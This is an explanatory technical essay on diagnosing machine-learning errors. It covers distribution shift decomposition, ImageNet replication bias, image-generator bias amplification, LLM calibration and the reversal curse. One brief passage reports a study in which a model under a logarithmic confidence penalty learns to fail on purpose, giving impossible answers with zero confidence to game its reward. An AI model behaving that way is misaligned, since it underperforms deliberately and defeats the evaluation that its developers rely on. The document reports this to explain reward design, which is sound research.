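In practice nobody knows the ideal predictor, but developers can measure a model's errors on different kinds of input. Suppose a model receives two kinds, A and B. Between training and use, the share of B rises from 10 to 60 per cent, and the model's error rate rises on both kinds. The middle row of the table is calculated from the new mix and the old error rates.

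| | Share of B | Error on A | Error on B | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | 10% | 4% | 20% | 5.6% |
| New mix, old error rates | 60% | 4% | 20% | 13.6% |
| In use | 60% | 8% | 24% | 17.6% |

Of the 12-point rise, 8 points come from the change in the mix and 4 from the higher error rates. The 8 points are the rise in B's share times the gap between the two error rates, or 0.5 × (20 − 4). The model has not changed, so if A and B describe the inputs completely, the higher error rates must come from a relation shift.

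If the model had erred on only 5 per cent of B, the same change in the mix would have added 0.5 × (5 − 4) = 0.5 points to its total error, raising it from 4.1 to 4.6 per cent before any change in the relation. The increase in error is sixteen times as large for the weaker model.

The 8 points count against the model only if a better predictor could have avoided them. If even the ideal predictor gets 20 per cent of B wrong, the deployment distribution has more hard cases, and no model could do better with those inputs. If the ideal predictor gets 4 per cent of A and 5 per cent of B wrong, the new mix adds only 0.5 points to its error, and the other 7.5 come from the model's weakness on B. The model was already weak on B in the held-out data, but B made up so little of them that the total error was only 5.6 per cent. This weakness may come from having too few training examples of B, so the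 comparison with the ideal predictor does not settle whether the data or the design caused the error.

Such estimates are also less precise than they look. A held-out set of 1,000 examples would include about 100 of type B, and an error rate of 20 per cent measured on 100 examples has a margin of error of about 8 points. The estimate that the mix accounts for 8 points could therefore be off by about 4.

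### DISDE and the overlap between two distributions

Real inputs have many features and do not come sorted into A and B. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, extend the calculation to such inputs with a method called DISDE, short for distribution shift decomposition. They compare the training and deployment relations only on inputs that are reasonably common in both distributions. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in training and in deployment, the weight of x in this shared distribution is proportional to

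p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The weight estimates come from a second classifier, trained to tell whether an input came from the training or the deployment distribution. Training inputs get the most weight when this classifier rates them most likely to be from deployment, and vice versa.

Write P, Q and S for the training, deployment and shared distributions of inputs. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on input x when the answers follow the training relation, and R_Q(x) its average loss when they follow the deployment relation. The rise in loss is then

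(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The terms measure, in order:

- the cost of meeting more of the hard inputs that were already familiar from training
- the cost of a changed relation on the shared inputs
- the cost of inputs that were rare or absent in training.

In the worked example, B makes up about 24 per cent of the shared distribution, and the terms come to 2.2, 4 and 5.8 points. The two input terms, 2.2 and 5.8, add up to the 8 points found earlier. Cai and colleagues warn that the split between these two can be somewhat arbitrary.

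They tried DISDE on a model that used census data to predict whether a person had a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, the model was right 70 per cent of the time there and 61 per cent in Maryland. They attributed a substantial part of this drop in accuracy to a relation shift, which they had created by leaving education out of the inputs. Education affects a person's chance of having a job, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated, so people with the same recorded features had different chances of having a job in the two states. When the researchers put education back and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70 per cent.

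The relation shift was therefore an input shift in a feature that was not among the model's inputs. In a similar example from Ng, a house of a given size costs far more in New York than in Detroit, so the relation between size and price differs between the two cities. If the developers add the city as an input, the conflict disappears. Whether a shift counts as an input shift or a relation shift thus depends on which inputs the developers chose, and that choice is part of the model design.

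Cai and colleagues also studied a shift they had not created, in a task of classifying land use in satellite images. The training images were from before 2013 and the deployment images from 2016 onwards. The researchers compared an ordinary network with one trained by a method called DANN, which pushes a network towards internal features that look alike in both sets of images. DANN was no more accurate on the newer images. When they applied DISDE to the networks' internal features, most of the ordinary network's loss came from a shift in the features. DANN reduced that loss but increased the loss from a changed relation between the features and land use, which accounted for most of its total loss. Both networks faced the same change in the world, so the type of shift DISDE reports can depend on how developers trained the network.

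DISDE needs labelled examples from deployment, though fewer than training a new model would take. It also needs enough overlap between the training and deployment distributions, because the relation term covers only the inputs they share. If the right answers changed mainly for inputs that were rare or absent in training, the resulting drop in performance would appear in the term for those inputs, and developers could mistake a relation shift for an input shift.

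### Shapley values for several changes at once

In the worked example, the order of the calculation makes no difference because the error rate rises by 4 points on both A and B. Suppose instead that the relation changes only for B. In use, the model still gets 4 per cent of A wrong but now 30 per cent of B, and its total error rises by 14 points, from 5.6 to 19.6 per cent. How much of that rise is attributed to each cause then depends on the method of calculation.

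| Method | Points due to the mix | Points due to the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 8 | 6 |
| Change the relation first | 13 | 1 |
| Average of the two orders | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| DISDE | 11.6 | 2.4 |

All four calculations are correct. Five of the 14 points arise only because both changes happened, and no measurement can show which change they belong to. Any method that gives one figure per cause has to split those five points by some rule.

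Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use the average over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide what a group of players has earned together. It works for any number of causes, so the researchers can consider a separate shift for each variable, such as patients' ages or vital signs. For each combination of shifts, they reweight the training examples to estimate how the model would perform if only those shifts had happened.

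The causes must come from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. Pneumonia, for example, causes shadows on X-rays. Suppose 80 per cent of patients with pneumonia have a shadow, compared with 10 per cent of other patients, and a winter outbreak raises the share of patients with pneumonia from 10 to 30 per cent. The share of X-rays with a shadow then rises from 17 to 31 per cent, which is an input shift. The chance that a patient with a shadow has pneumonia rises from 47 to 77 per cent, which is a relation shift. The only underlying change is in how common the disease is, and the Shapley method will attribute the whole effect to it if the graph has an arrow from disease to X-ray. If the arrow were reversed, the method would divide the effect between two causes. Zhang and colleagues note that, in general, nobody can tell the direction of the arrow from such data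 alone.

They also assume that the researchers have observed every variable in the graph, that each part of the causal process can shift independently of the others, and that the training data cover the values that occur in deployment.

Their medical example was a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. It was trained on data from patients at hospitals in the American Midwest, and they tested it on 250 patients from the South. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.0366 higher (worse) in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of that increase, or 29.5 per cent, to the patients' ages.

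Zhang and colleagues created part of this shift by removing some of the older patients from the training data, because earlier work had found only limited drops in performance between these regions. The age result therefore shows that the method can find a cause that researchers have deliberately introduced. Nobody knows the right attribution for the other 70 per cent, and the method's attribution depends on a causal graph that drew on an earlier attempt to infer causes from the same database.

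In another case, with no planted shift, they trained models to find tumours in tissue images from one hospital and tested them on images from four others. Most of the loss of accuracy came from input shift. They assumed that the image determines the label, since pathologists label the images by looking at them.

### Newer methods

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division into input and relation shifts to groups within the data. A model whose average accuracy falls from 85 to 83 per cent may have become much worse for some patients and no worse for the rest. The paper's method, SHIFT, tests whether either kind of shift has caused a large drop in performance for any sizeable group. If so, it tests which variables could account for the drop.

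One of their models predicted which patients would return to hospital unexpectedly. They trained it at an academic hospital and moved it to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 per cent on average, but by 15.4 per cent in a group that made up two-fifths of the new hospital's patients. The number of emergency visits stood out as a possible cause of both the input shift and the relation shift. Singh and colleagues suspected that this variable meant different things at the two hospitals, and found that staff had extracted it from the records in different ways. After they corrected this, input shift no longer caused a significant drop in any group.

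A developer who stopped at "input shift" might have collected data from more patients at the new hospital, when the fault was in the code that prepared the records. The test was useful because it helped people decide where to look. It cannot prove that a variable is responsible, because SHIFT flags any variable that can't be ruled out from the data, and few can be ruled out when the dataset is small.

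*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) focuses on relation shifts and looks for the smallest set of features whose link to the answer must have changed. It cites earlier research in which relation shift was the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real examples. The tissue images showed the opposite, so developers should not assume that one kind of shift is the usual cause.

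Some methods identify a cause by elimination. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) is about credit scores that have become worse at separating borrowers who repay from those who default. It tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains the decline, then whether input shift does, and attributes whatever remains to degradation of the model. This inference is risky because the remainder can also come from a feature that nobody recorded, such as education in the West Virginia data, or from a change in how lenders define default. Testing the causes in a fixed order also brings back the problem of dividing effects they produce jointly.

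All these methods need some correct answers from deployment. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that, without them, developers can reliably predict a loss of performance only under special assumptions, such as the absence of relation shift. *TRACE* (2026) addresses the related decision of whether to replace a model with one trained on shifted data. It gives an upper bound on how much the error on the original distribution could change, and splits that bound into parts due to the new model, the shift and the finite samples.

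### A new test set that was harder than intended

The held-out test assumes that the fresh data are of the training kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to create such data for ImageNet. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid annotators to check them with the same kind of task. Every classifier they tested was less accurate on the new set, ImageNet-v2, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points.

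Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy. The first was chance, but its effect was too small, since 10,000 photographs give a margin of error of about 1 point. The second was that researchers had spent a decade tuning their classifiers to the old test set. In that case the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, but classifiers that scored higher on the old set lost less, with each extra point there matched by about 1.1 points on the new set. The remaining explanation was some difference between the old and new photographs. The researchers concluded that the new ones were slightly harder and that classifiers still could not generalise reliably, even in a carefully controlled repeat of the test.

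They had tried to match the difficulty of the old photographs by choosing new ones with similar selection frequencies. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of annotators who agreed that it showed the object in its label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in this matching. Each photograph had only about ten annotators, so its measured frequency depended partly on chance.

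Suppose 90 per cent of annotators would accept a clear photograph and 60 per cent would accept an unclear one. The chance that exactly nine out of ten annotators accept a photograph is then 39 per cent if it is clear and 4 per cent if it is unclear. If the pool of candidates has ten unclear photographs for every clear one, about half of those that score nine out of ten are unclear. In a collection with equal numbers of each, only about 9 per cent would be. ImageNet's makers had already filtered out most unclear photographs, whereas the new candidates came straight from a search. Matching new photographs to ImageNet's by score therefore brought in harder ones.

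Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 annotators for each photograph. The average was 85.2 per cent for the old set and 80.7 per cent for the new one, although the new set had averaged slightly higher in the original measurements. They then estimated how accurate the classifiers would be if the two sets had the same true frequencies. A simple adjustment reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the noise that remained even with 40 annotators reduced it to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, while another correction method gave a drop of 4.6 points.

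So roughly 8 of the 11.7 points came from an input shift that the researchers had introduced by accident. Recht and colleagues were right that the new photographs were harder, but most of the drop would not have occurred on new photographs as hard as the old ones. The remaining 3.6 points could come from another small difference between the sets or from tuning to the old set, and the data cannot separate the two. The correction does not undermine the finding that CLIP lost only about half as much as other classifiers, because all of them were tested on the same photographs.

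### An image generator that seemed to exaggerate

A mismatched comparison can also make a model appear to add bias of its own. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written prompts and learned from captioned images on the web. They compared the share of women in its pictures of 62 occupations with the share in training images whose captions named the same occupation. For each occupation,

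amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training images. If 25 per cent of the engineers in the training images are women but only 10 per cent of those in the generated pictures, the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

The average over all occupations and four prompts was 12.57 points. A model that merely reproduced its training data should score about zero, so this result suggests that Stable Diffusion's design or training strengthened the stereotypes.

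But the prompts did not resemble the captions. A typical prompt, "A photo of the face of an engineer", didn't mention gender, while more than half of the captions did. People mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Among pictures of mechanics, 68 per cent of the captions for women mentioned gender, against 30 per cent of those for men. If 20 of 100 pictured mechanics are women, leaving out the captions that mention gender removes about 14 of the 20 women and 24 of the 80 men, and only 10 per cent of the remaining mechanics are women. A prompt that doesn't mention gender resembles those remaining captions, so a model that accurately reproduced its training data would draw women about 10 per cent of the time.

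Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison fairer in several ways.

| Training images compared with the generated pictures | Amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded like the prompts that do not mention gender | 4.35 |
| All captions, also used word for word as the prompts | 0.68 |

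The figure of 0.68 slightly understates the amplification, because many of those captions specify a gender and Stable Diffusion nearly always drew the gender specified. For captions that did not mention gender, the amplification was 2.05 points. The captions were also in the training data, so the model may have memorized some of the images paired with them. A stricter test would use captions and images that were not in the training data.

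Some amplification remains unexplained. Even with the best-matched captions, amplification was 8.72 points for the prompt "A portrait photo of" a worker, compared with 1.11 for the prompt about the worker's face. Stable Diffusion also uses part of CLIP to process its prompts. CLIP's training data are not public, and Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the effect of that component. Other systems do amplify imbalances. PULSE's search, for example, made the rarer animal almost disappear. For Stable Diffusion, most of the apparent amplification came from comparing prompts with captions of a different kind. The stereotypes in its pictures are still real, but they come largely from its training data.

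## What can a calibration check show?

The held-out test compares a model's error rates on new data like its training data and on data from use. If the model also attaches a probability to each answer, developers can compare how often it is right at each level of confidence in the two sets. When answers with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time on held-out data but only 60 per cent of the time in use, the usual diagnosis is a mismatch between the training and deployment distributions. If such answers are right only 60 per cent of the time on held-out data too, the fault is in the model itself, because held-out data come from the training distribution and a mismatch cannot be the reason.

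Neither diagnosis goes as far as it seems to. Given enough answers to rule out chance, a drop from 80 to 60 per cent does prove that the two distributions differ. It does not prove that any right answer has changed, or that the training data are to blame. Imagine a model that gives 80 per cent confidence to easy and hard questions alike, and gets 90 per cent of the easy ones and 70 per cent of the hard ones right. If the held-out data have equal numbers of each, the model is right 80 per cent of the time and therefore calibrated. If nine in ten of the users' questions are hard, it is right only

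0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 70 = 72

per cent of the time, although this is a pure input shift. A model that gave the easy questions 90 per cent and the hard ones 70 per cent would have stayed calibrated whatever the mix. The shift exposed a weakness that the average over the held-out data had hidden.

Under a relation shift, even the ideal predictor loses its calibration. For the X-rays that New York and Indiana hospitals label differently, a forecast of 70 per cent is exactly right in New York but 50 points too high in Indiana.

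In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022), Kumar, Ma and colleagues adjusted classifiers until their average confidence on held-out data matched their accuracy there. On shifted data, such as satellite records from another continent or photographs instead of sketches, models calibrated this way are usually very miscalibrated. Because miscalibration is likely after most shifts, it is weak evidence about which kind of shift has happened.

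Miscalibration on held-out data rules out a mismatch between training and test data as the cause, but leaves several other possible causes. Kumar and colleagues explain how large networks become overconfident. Such a network can memorise its training examples. Once it gets them all right, training can still lower the loss by enlarging the weights, which raises the network's confidence. That confidence is justified on the training examples but not on new ones. A smaller network, a different objective or more examples might each have prevented this, so the check cannot show whether the design, the objective or the amount of data is responsible.

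Developers can often fix this kind of overconfidence with a single number. A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a number T above 1, called the temperature, brings the probabilities closer together. If there are two possible answers and their scores differ by 4, the classifier gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 98 per cent. With T = 2, that probability falls to 88 per cent. The classifier still picks the same answer, so the adjustment doesn't remove any mistakes.

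### Why prediction loss tends to produce calibration

Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, restate a classical result that splits a model's loss in two. For squared error, let p be a forecast, y the outcome (1 or 0), and r the share of cases with that forecast in which the event happens. Then

E[(y − p)²] = E[(p − r)²] + E[r(1 − r)].

The term containing p − r is the calibration error. The other term, the refinement error, is small when the forecasts separate cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't. Developers never know the ideal predictor's probabilities, but they can estimate r by counting.

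A miscalibrated predictor outputs some probability p in cases where the event happens at a different rate r. It could lower its loss by outputting r in those cases, so the predictor with the lowest loss must be calibrated. This holds for every strictly proper loss, including cross-entropy. A loss is strictly proper if its average is lowest only when the forecast equals the true probability.

Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about pretraining. The miscalibration term in their bound on hallucination, δ, is the gap between a, the share of the model's output above a probability threshold, and b, the share of the training distribution above it. Now multiply the model's probability for every text above the threshold by a factor s, and divide all its probabilities by 1 − a + sa so that they add up to 1 again. The rescaling adds ln s to the log probability of a share b of the training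 distribution and subtracts ln(1 − a + sa) from all of it, so the cross-entropy loss L becomes

L(s) = L(1) − b ln s + ln(1 − a + sa).

At s = 1 the slope of this curve is a − b, and the size of that slope is δ.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the model's output lies above the threshold but only 60 per cent of the training distribution does, so the gap δ is 0.3. If we multiply the model's probabilities above the threshold by s and then rescale all its probabilities to sum to one, the slope of the loss at s = 1 is also 0.3, so reducing s lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at s = 1/6, where the model's share above the threshold is 60 per cent and the loss has fallen by 0.31. If the model's design allows this sort of rescaling and training has reached a point where no small change lowers the loss, δ must be zero.

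A δ of zero is much weaker than full calibration, because it concerns only one threshold. The derivation also uses the loss over the whole training distribution, so a network that lowers the loss only on its training examples, by memorising them, can still become overconfident.

### Language models before and after post-training

Pretraining uses a proper loss, while post-training often rewards something else, so we would expect post-training to worsen calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a well-known example. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained GPT-4's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched how often those options were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards.

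Developers seldom publish such figures now. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed reports on nine newer models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

Outsiders can make the comparison themselves when a model's weights are public. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six such models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and measured their expected calibration error. To calculate this error, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If a bin of 600 predictions has a gap of 10 points and a bin of 400 has a gap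 of 5, the error is 8 points.

The table gives the results in percentage points. The researchers ran each post-trained model with the plain prompt they used for the pretrained model, and also in the chat format users normally see.

| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 4 | 24 | 24 |
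| Qwen3 (30B) | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 6 | 38 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 10 | 22 | 25 |

Post-training raised the calibration error by 13 points on average, and the chat format added about 3 more. Accuracy also improved, by nearly 4 points from post-training alone, even though the probabilities became a worse guide to when the models' answers were right.

Both versions of each model shared the same pretraining text, so that text cannot explain the difference. But post-training changes the data and the objective together. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer to separating them by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was only pretrained, the second was also trained to imitate example answers, and the third went through both stages and then direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answers that raters preferred. Pretraining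 and imitation both use a proper loss, but preference optimisation does not. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

This points to the objective, although the preference-trained version had also seen new data. But *BaseCal* (2026) cites evidence that training a model to imitate example answers can also cause overconfidence. For models that read images as well as text, *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that post-training improved calibration more often than it harmed it. The effect of post-training on calibration probably depends on what it rewards.

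Rewarding only correct answers could cause overconfidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one with a 60 per cent chance of being right and the other with a 40 per cent chance. A model that picks them at those rates scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while one that always picks the likelier answer scores 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability for that answer towards 100 per cent, even though the answer is right only 60 per cent of the time.

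None of these tests used held-out data in the strict sense, because exam questions are not a sample of either the pretraining text or the post-training examples. Comparing two versions of one model on the same questions avoids this problem, but a single measurement does not. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96 per cent, it was right 93 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55 per cent of the time at the same level of confidence. GPT-3.5 was clearly overconfident about medicine, but without a figure for data like its training data, we can't tell whether the cause was a mismatch between that data and the exam questions or a fault that affected all its answers.

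### Restoring calibration

The easiest way to correct a model's confidence is to rescale it after training. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini gave a confidence of exactly 100 per cent on 45.7 per cent of MMLU questions. After rescaling, the average calibration error of the models in that study was below 5 per cent on most tests. But answers that had the same confidence before rescaling still have the same confidence afterwards, so rescaling cannot identify the mistakes among those 45.7 per cent.

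*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) gives an example of rescaled confidence that was well calibrated but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On Humicroedit, a dataset of news headlines edited to be funny, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence had a calibration error of 27 points, which rescaling reduced to less than 1 point. The Brier score, or average squared error, improved only from 0.320 to 0.233, and a forecaster who said 50 per cent every time would score 0.25.

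Wording can also help. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were, on average, 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence therefore improved calibration without retraining.

Developers can also change the reward. In a method that Damani and colleagues devised, the model states a confidence q along with its answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as

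R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model does best to state q = p, and its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². A more reliable answer always earns more, so the model has reason to be both accurate and honest.

If developers replaced the squared penalty with a logarithmic one, which is also proper, a model could score better by failing on purpose. With a 34 per cent chance of being right, it would average about −0.3 points for an honest attempt but 0 for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence.

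*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that this happened in a toy task in which a model had to predict the next of several options. With the logarithmic penalty, the model soon gave an impossible answer with zero confidence nearly every time. Its accuracy and calibration error were both zero. With the squared penalty, it was right 34.4 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 2 points. But its Brier score of 0.22 was about what it would have got by stating 34 per cent confidence in every answer, though the task may have offered little information for telling good guesses from bad ones.

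### What a calibrated model can still get wrong

People want calibrated forecasts so that they can act on them. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, shows that someone who takes a calibrated forecast at face value does as well on average as anyone could with that forecast alone. But a much better forecast may exist. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, a person suffers a loss of 0.1 from carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 from getting caught in the rain without one. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days. A forecaster who always says 30 per cent is calibrated, and the person does best by carrying an umbrella every day, for an average loss of 0.07. Another forecaster, also calibrated, says 0 per cent on half the days and 60 per cent on the rest. With that forecast, the person carries an umbrella only half the time, and the average loss falls to 0.02.

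A calibrated probability also doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. A model may give 50 per cent to heads on a coin toss and 50 per cent to each answer to a yes-or-no factual question it knows nothing about. It could be calibrated on both kinds of question, but more training data would help only with the factual ones. Anyone trying to tell whether the data caused an error needs this distinction, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the standard measures don't capture it.

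The expected calibration error can also change abruptly with the choice of bins. Suppose half of all cases are positive, and a predictor gives every positive case a 50.1 per cent chance of being positive and every negative case a 49.9 per cent chance. If researchers put the two forecasts in separate bins, the calibration error is about 50 points, because one bin contains only positive cases and the other only negative ones. If both forecasts fall in one bin, the error is zero, because the average forecast and the share of positive cases are both 50 per cent.

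Averages over the whole population can hide groups, as they did with the easy and hard questions. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. For each group g and each forecast v,

E[y | p(x) = v and x is in g] = v.

One way to achieve it is to look for a group in which some forecast is too high or too low, correct the forecast for that group, and repeat until no large gaps remain. Each correction also makes the predictions more accurate. Changing 80 per cent to 90 for the easy questions and 70 for the hard ones reduces the average squared error from 0.16 to 0.15.

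Multicalibration, meaning calibration within subgroups, helps narrow down the cause of an error. If a model is calibrated on easy questions and on hard ones, changing the mix of the two won't make it miscalibrated. So if it becomes miscalibrated on hard questions after deployment, either the right answers have changed or the hard questions differ in kind from those it was checked on.

However, developers have to choose the groups in advance, and they need enough labelled examples of each group and inputs that identify it. If a model cannot distinguish New York X-rays from Indiana ones, no single forecast can match both labelling rates, 70 and 20 per cent. Verma and colleagues prove more generally that when one predictor has to serve several distributions, even the one with the best worst-case performance can be unevenly calibrated across them.

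Checks on held-out data don't cover kinds of input that are missing from the training distribution. A classifier calibrated on photographs of cats and dogs could misclassify every cartoon with 90 per cent confidence. Like the held-out error test, a calibration check also misses faulty labels, such as those caused by the X-ray labeller's missed negations.

### A health score calibrated for cost

A model can be calibrated within groups and still be unfair to one of them, as the American health risk score shows. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the score's inputs, outputs and objective, along with the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital. The score did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme of extra care if their predicted costs for the coming year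 were above the 97th percentile.

The score was well calibrated across race for costs but not for illness. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Both results are possible because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

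Sampling is a poor explanation for this. Having too few records of Black patients should have made the score worse at predicting their costs, but it predicted them about as well as White patients' costs. More records of the same kind would have made the cost predictions more accurate, but even an accurate prediction of cost ranks a Black patient below an equally sick White one.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the choice of target directly by training three new predictors on the same hospital's patients, changing only what each predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each predictor rated highest in a held-out third of the sample.

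| Target of prediction | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-rated group. Comparing the total-cost predictor with the commercial score also gives a rough test of sampling, because the predictor was trained on this hospital's patients and the commercial score on a national dataset. The predictor's highest-rated group was 14.1 per cent Black, against 17.7 per cent for the commercial score in the full sample, so training on local patients did nothing to solve the problem.

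The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then kept the same patients, inputs and training process but trained the model to predict an index combining cost and health instead of future cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

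Optum, the company behind the score, called the study's conclusions "misleading". According to Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, it objected that health systems use many kinds of information besides cost to choose patients. Doctors did have a say at this hospital, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. That share would have been 18.3 per cent if patients had been picked at random among those with similar scores, and 29.2 per cent if those with the worst predicted health had been picked.

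The error is better attributed to the objective than to the data, because the remedy used by Obermeyer and colleagues changed what the score predicted without correcting any cost records. They describe this remedy as changing the data, "specifically, the labels we give it". The developers could not have found this fault with a calibration check while they compared the score only with costs.

### Combining held-out and deployment results

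The table below therefore applies when developers check calibration against the outcome they care about, with correct labels and enough cases from both distributions to rule out chance.

| Held-out data | Deployment data | What this supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Calibrated | No sign of a mismatch | Whether the forecasts are informative, and whether groups differ |
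| Calibrated overall | Miscalibrated | The distributions differ | Whether the right answers changed, the mix changed or the inputs are new |
| Calibrated within each group | Miscalibrated within a group | A change inside that group, which a new mix of groups cannot explain | Whether the right answers changed or the group's inputs did |
| Miscalibrated | Miscalibrated by about as much | A fault in the model, with no sign of a mismatch | Whether it comes from the design, the objective or too few examples |
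| Miscalibrated | Miscalibrated by much more | A fault in the model and a mismatch | How much of the error each one causes |
| Miscalibrated | Calibrated | A mismatch that happens to offset the model's fault | Whether the two will go on cancelling out |

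## If changing the data removes an error, were the data its cause?

Held-out tests and calibration checks often can't determine which of several possible causes produced an error, so developers try a repair and see whether the error goes away. If new training data remove it, they usually conclude that the old data caused it. The reversal curse is a good test of this inference because researchers have reduced it by changing the data, the objective or the architecture.

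A language model trained on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" can complete that sentence but usually cannot name Mary Stone's husband. The failure concerns facts stored in the model's weights. If the sentence is in the prompt, a strong model can generally answer in either direction. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to the order of the words and rules out the idea that models do not understand inverse relations such as husband and wife. It reports that models trained on facts in both orders answer forward and reversed questions almost equally well.

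### Adding statements that carry no information

Writing every fact both ways works, but it puts the answer to the reversed question in the training data. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a data remedy that avoids this in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They paired names at random into 100 couples and trained a small Llama model on statements such as "The husband of Alice is Bob". The model answered almost none of the reversed questions, but accuracy rose to about 50 per cent when they added statements that link a person to themselves.

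The result depended on the wording. With "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts. The version that reached 50 per cent used "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", along with "The name of Bob is Bob" and six copies of each original fact. Of these statements, only the original fact identifies who is married to Bob.

Ma and colleagues explain the effect with a proof about a one-layer transformer. A single couple is enough to show the idea. Imagine a table of how strongly each name in a question supports each name as the answer:

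| | Alice in the question | Bob in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Alice as the answer | 1 | x |
| Bob as the answer | 1 | 1 |

The original fact sets the entry in the bottom left, and the identity statements set the two on the diagonal. Nothing in the training data sets x, which the model needs for the reversed question. But gradient descent on this kind of network tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of complexity that is lower when the rows repeat each other. For x between 0 and 1, the norm is

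√(4 + (1 − x)²),

which is smallest when x = 1. The learner therefore fills in the missing entry correctly. Without the identity statements, the simplest table has a 1 in the bottom left and zeros everywhere else, so x is 0 and the model cannot answer.

So the data remedy works only because the learner has a suitable inductive bias. Ma and colleagues' experiments on the Llama model support this, since the size of the improvement depended on design choices. With the same added statements, accuracy was 12, 55 or 33 per cent depending on the strength of weight decay, an optimisation setting that keeps weights small. It was nearly 100 per cent when each name was a single token and 10 per cent when each name was three tokens long.

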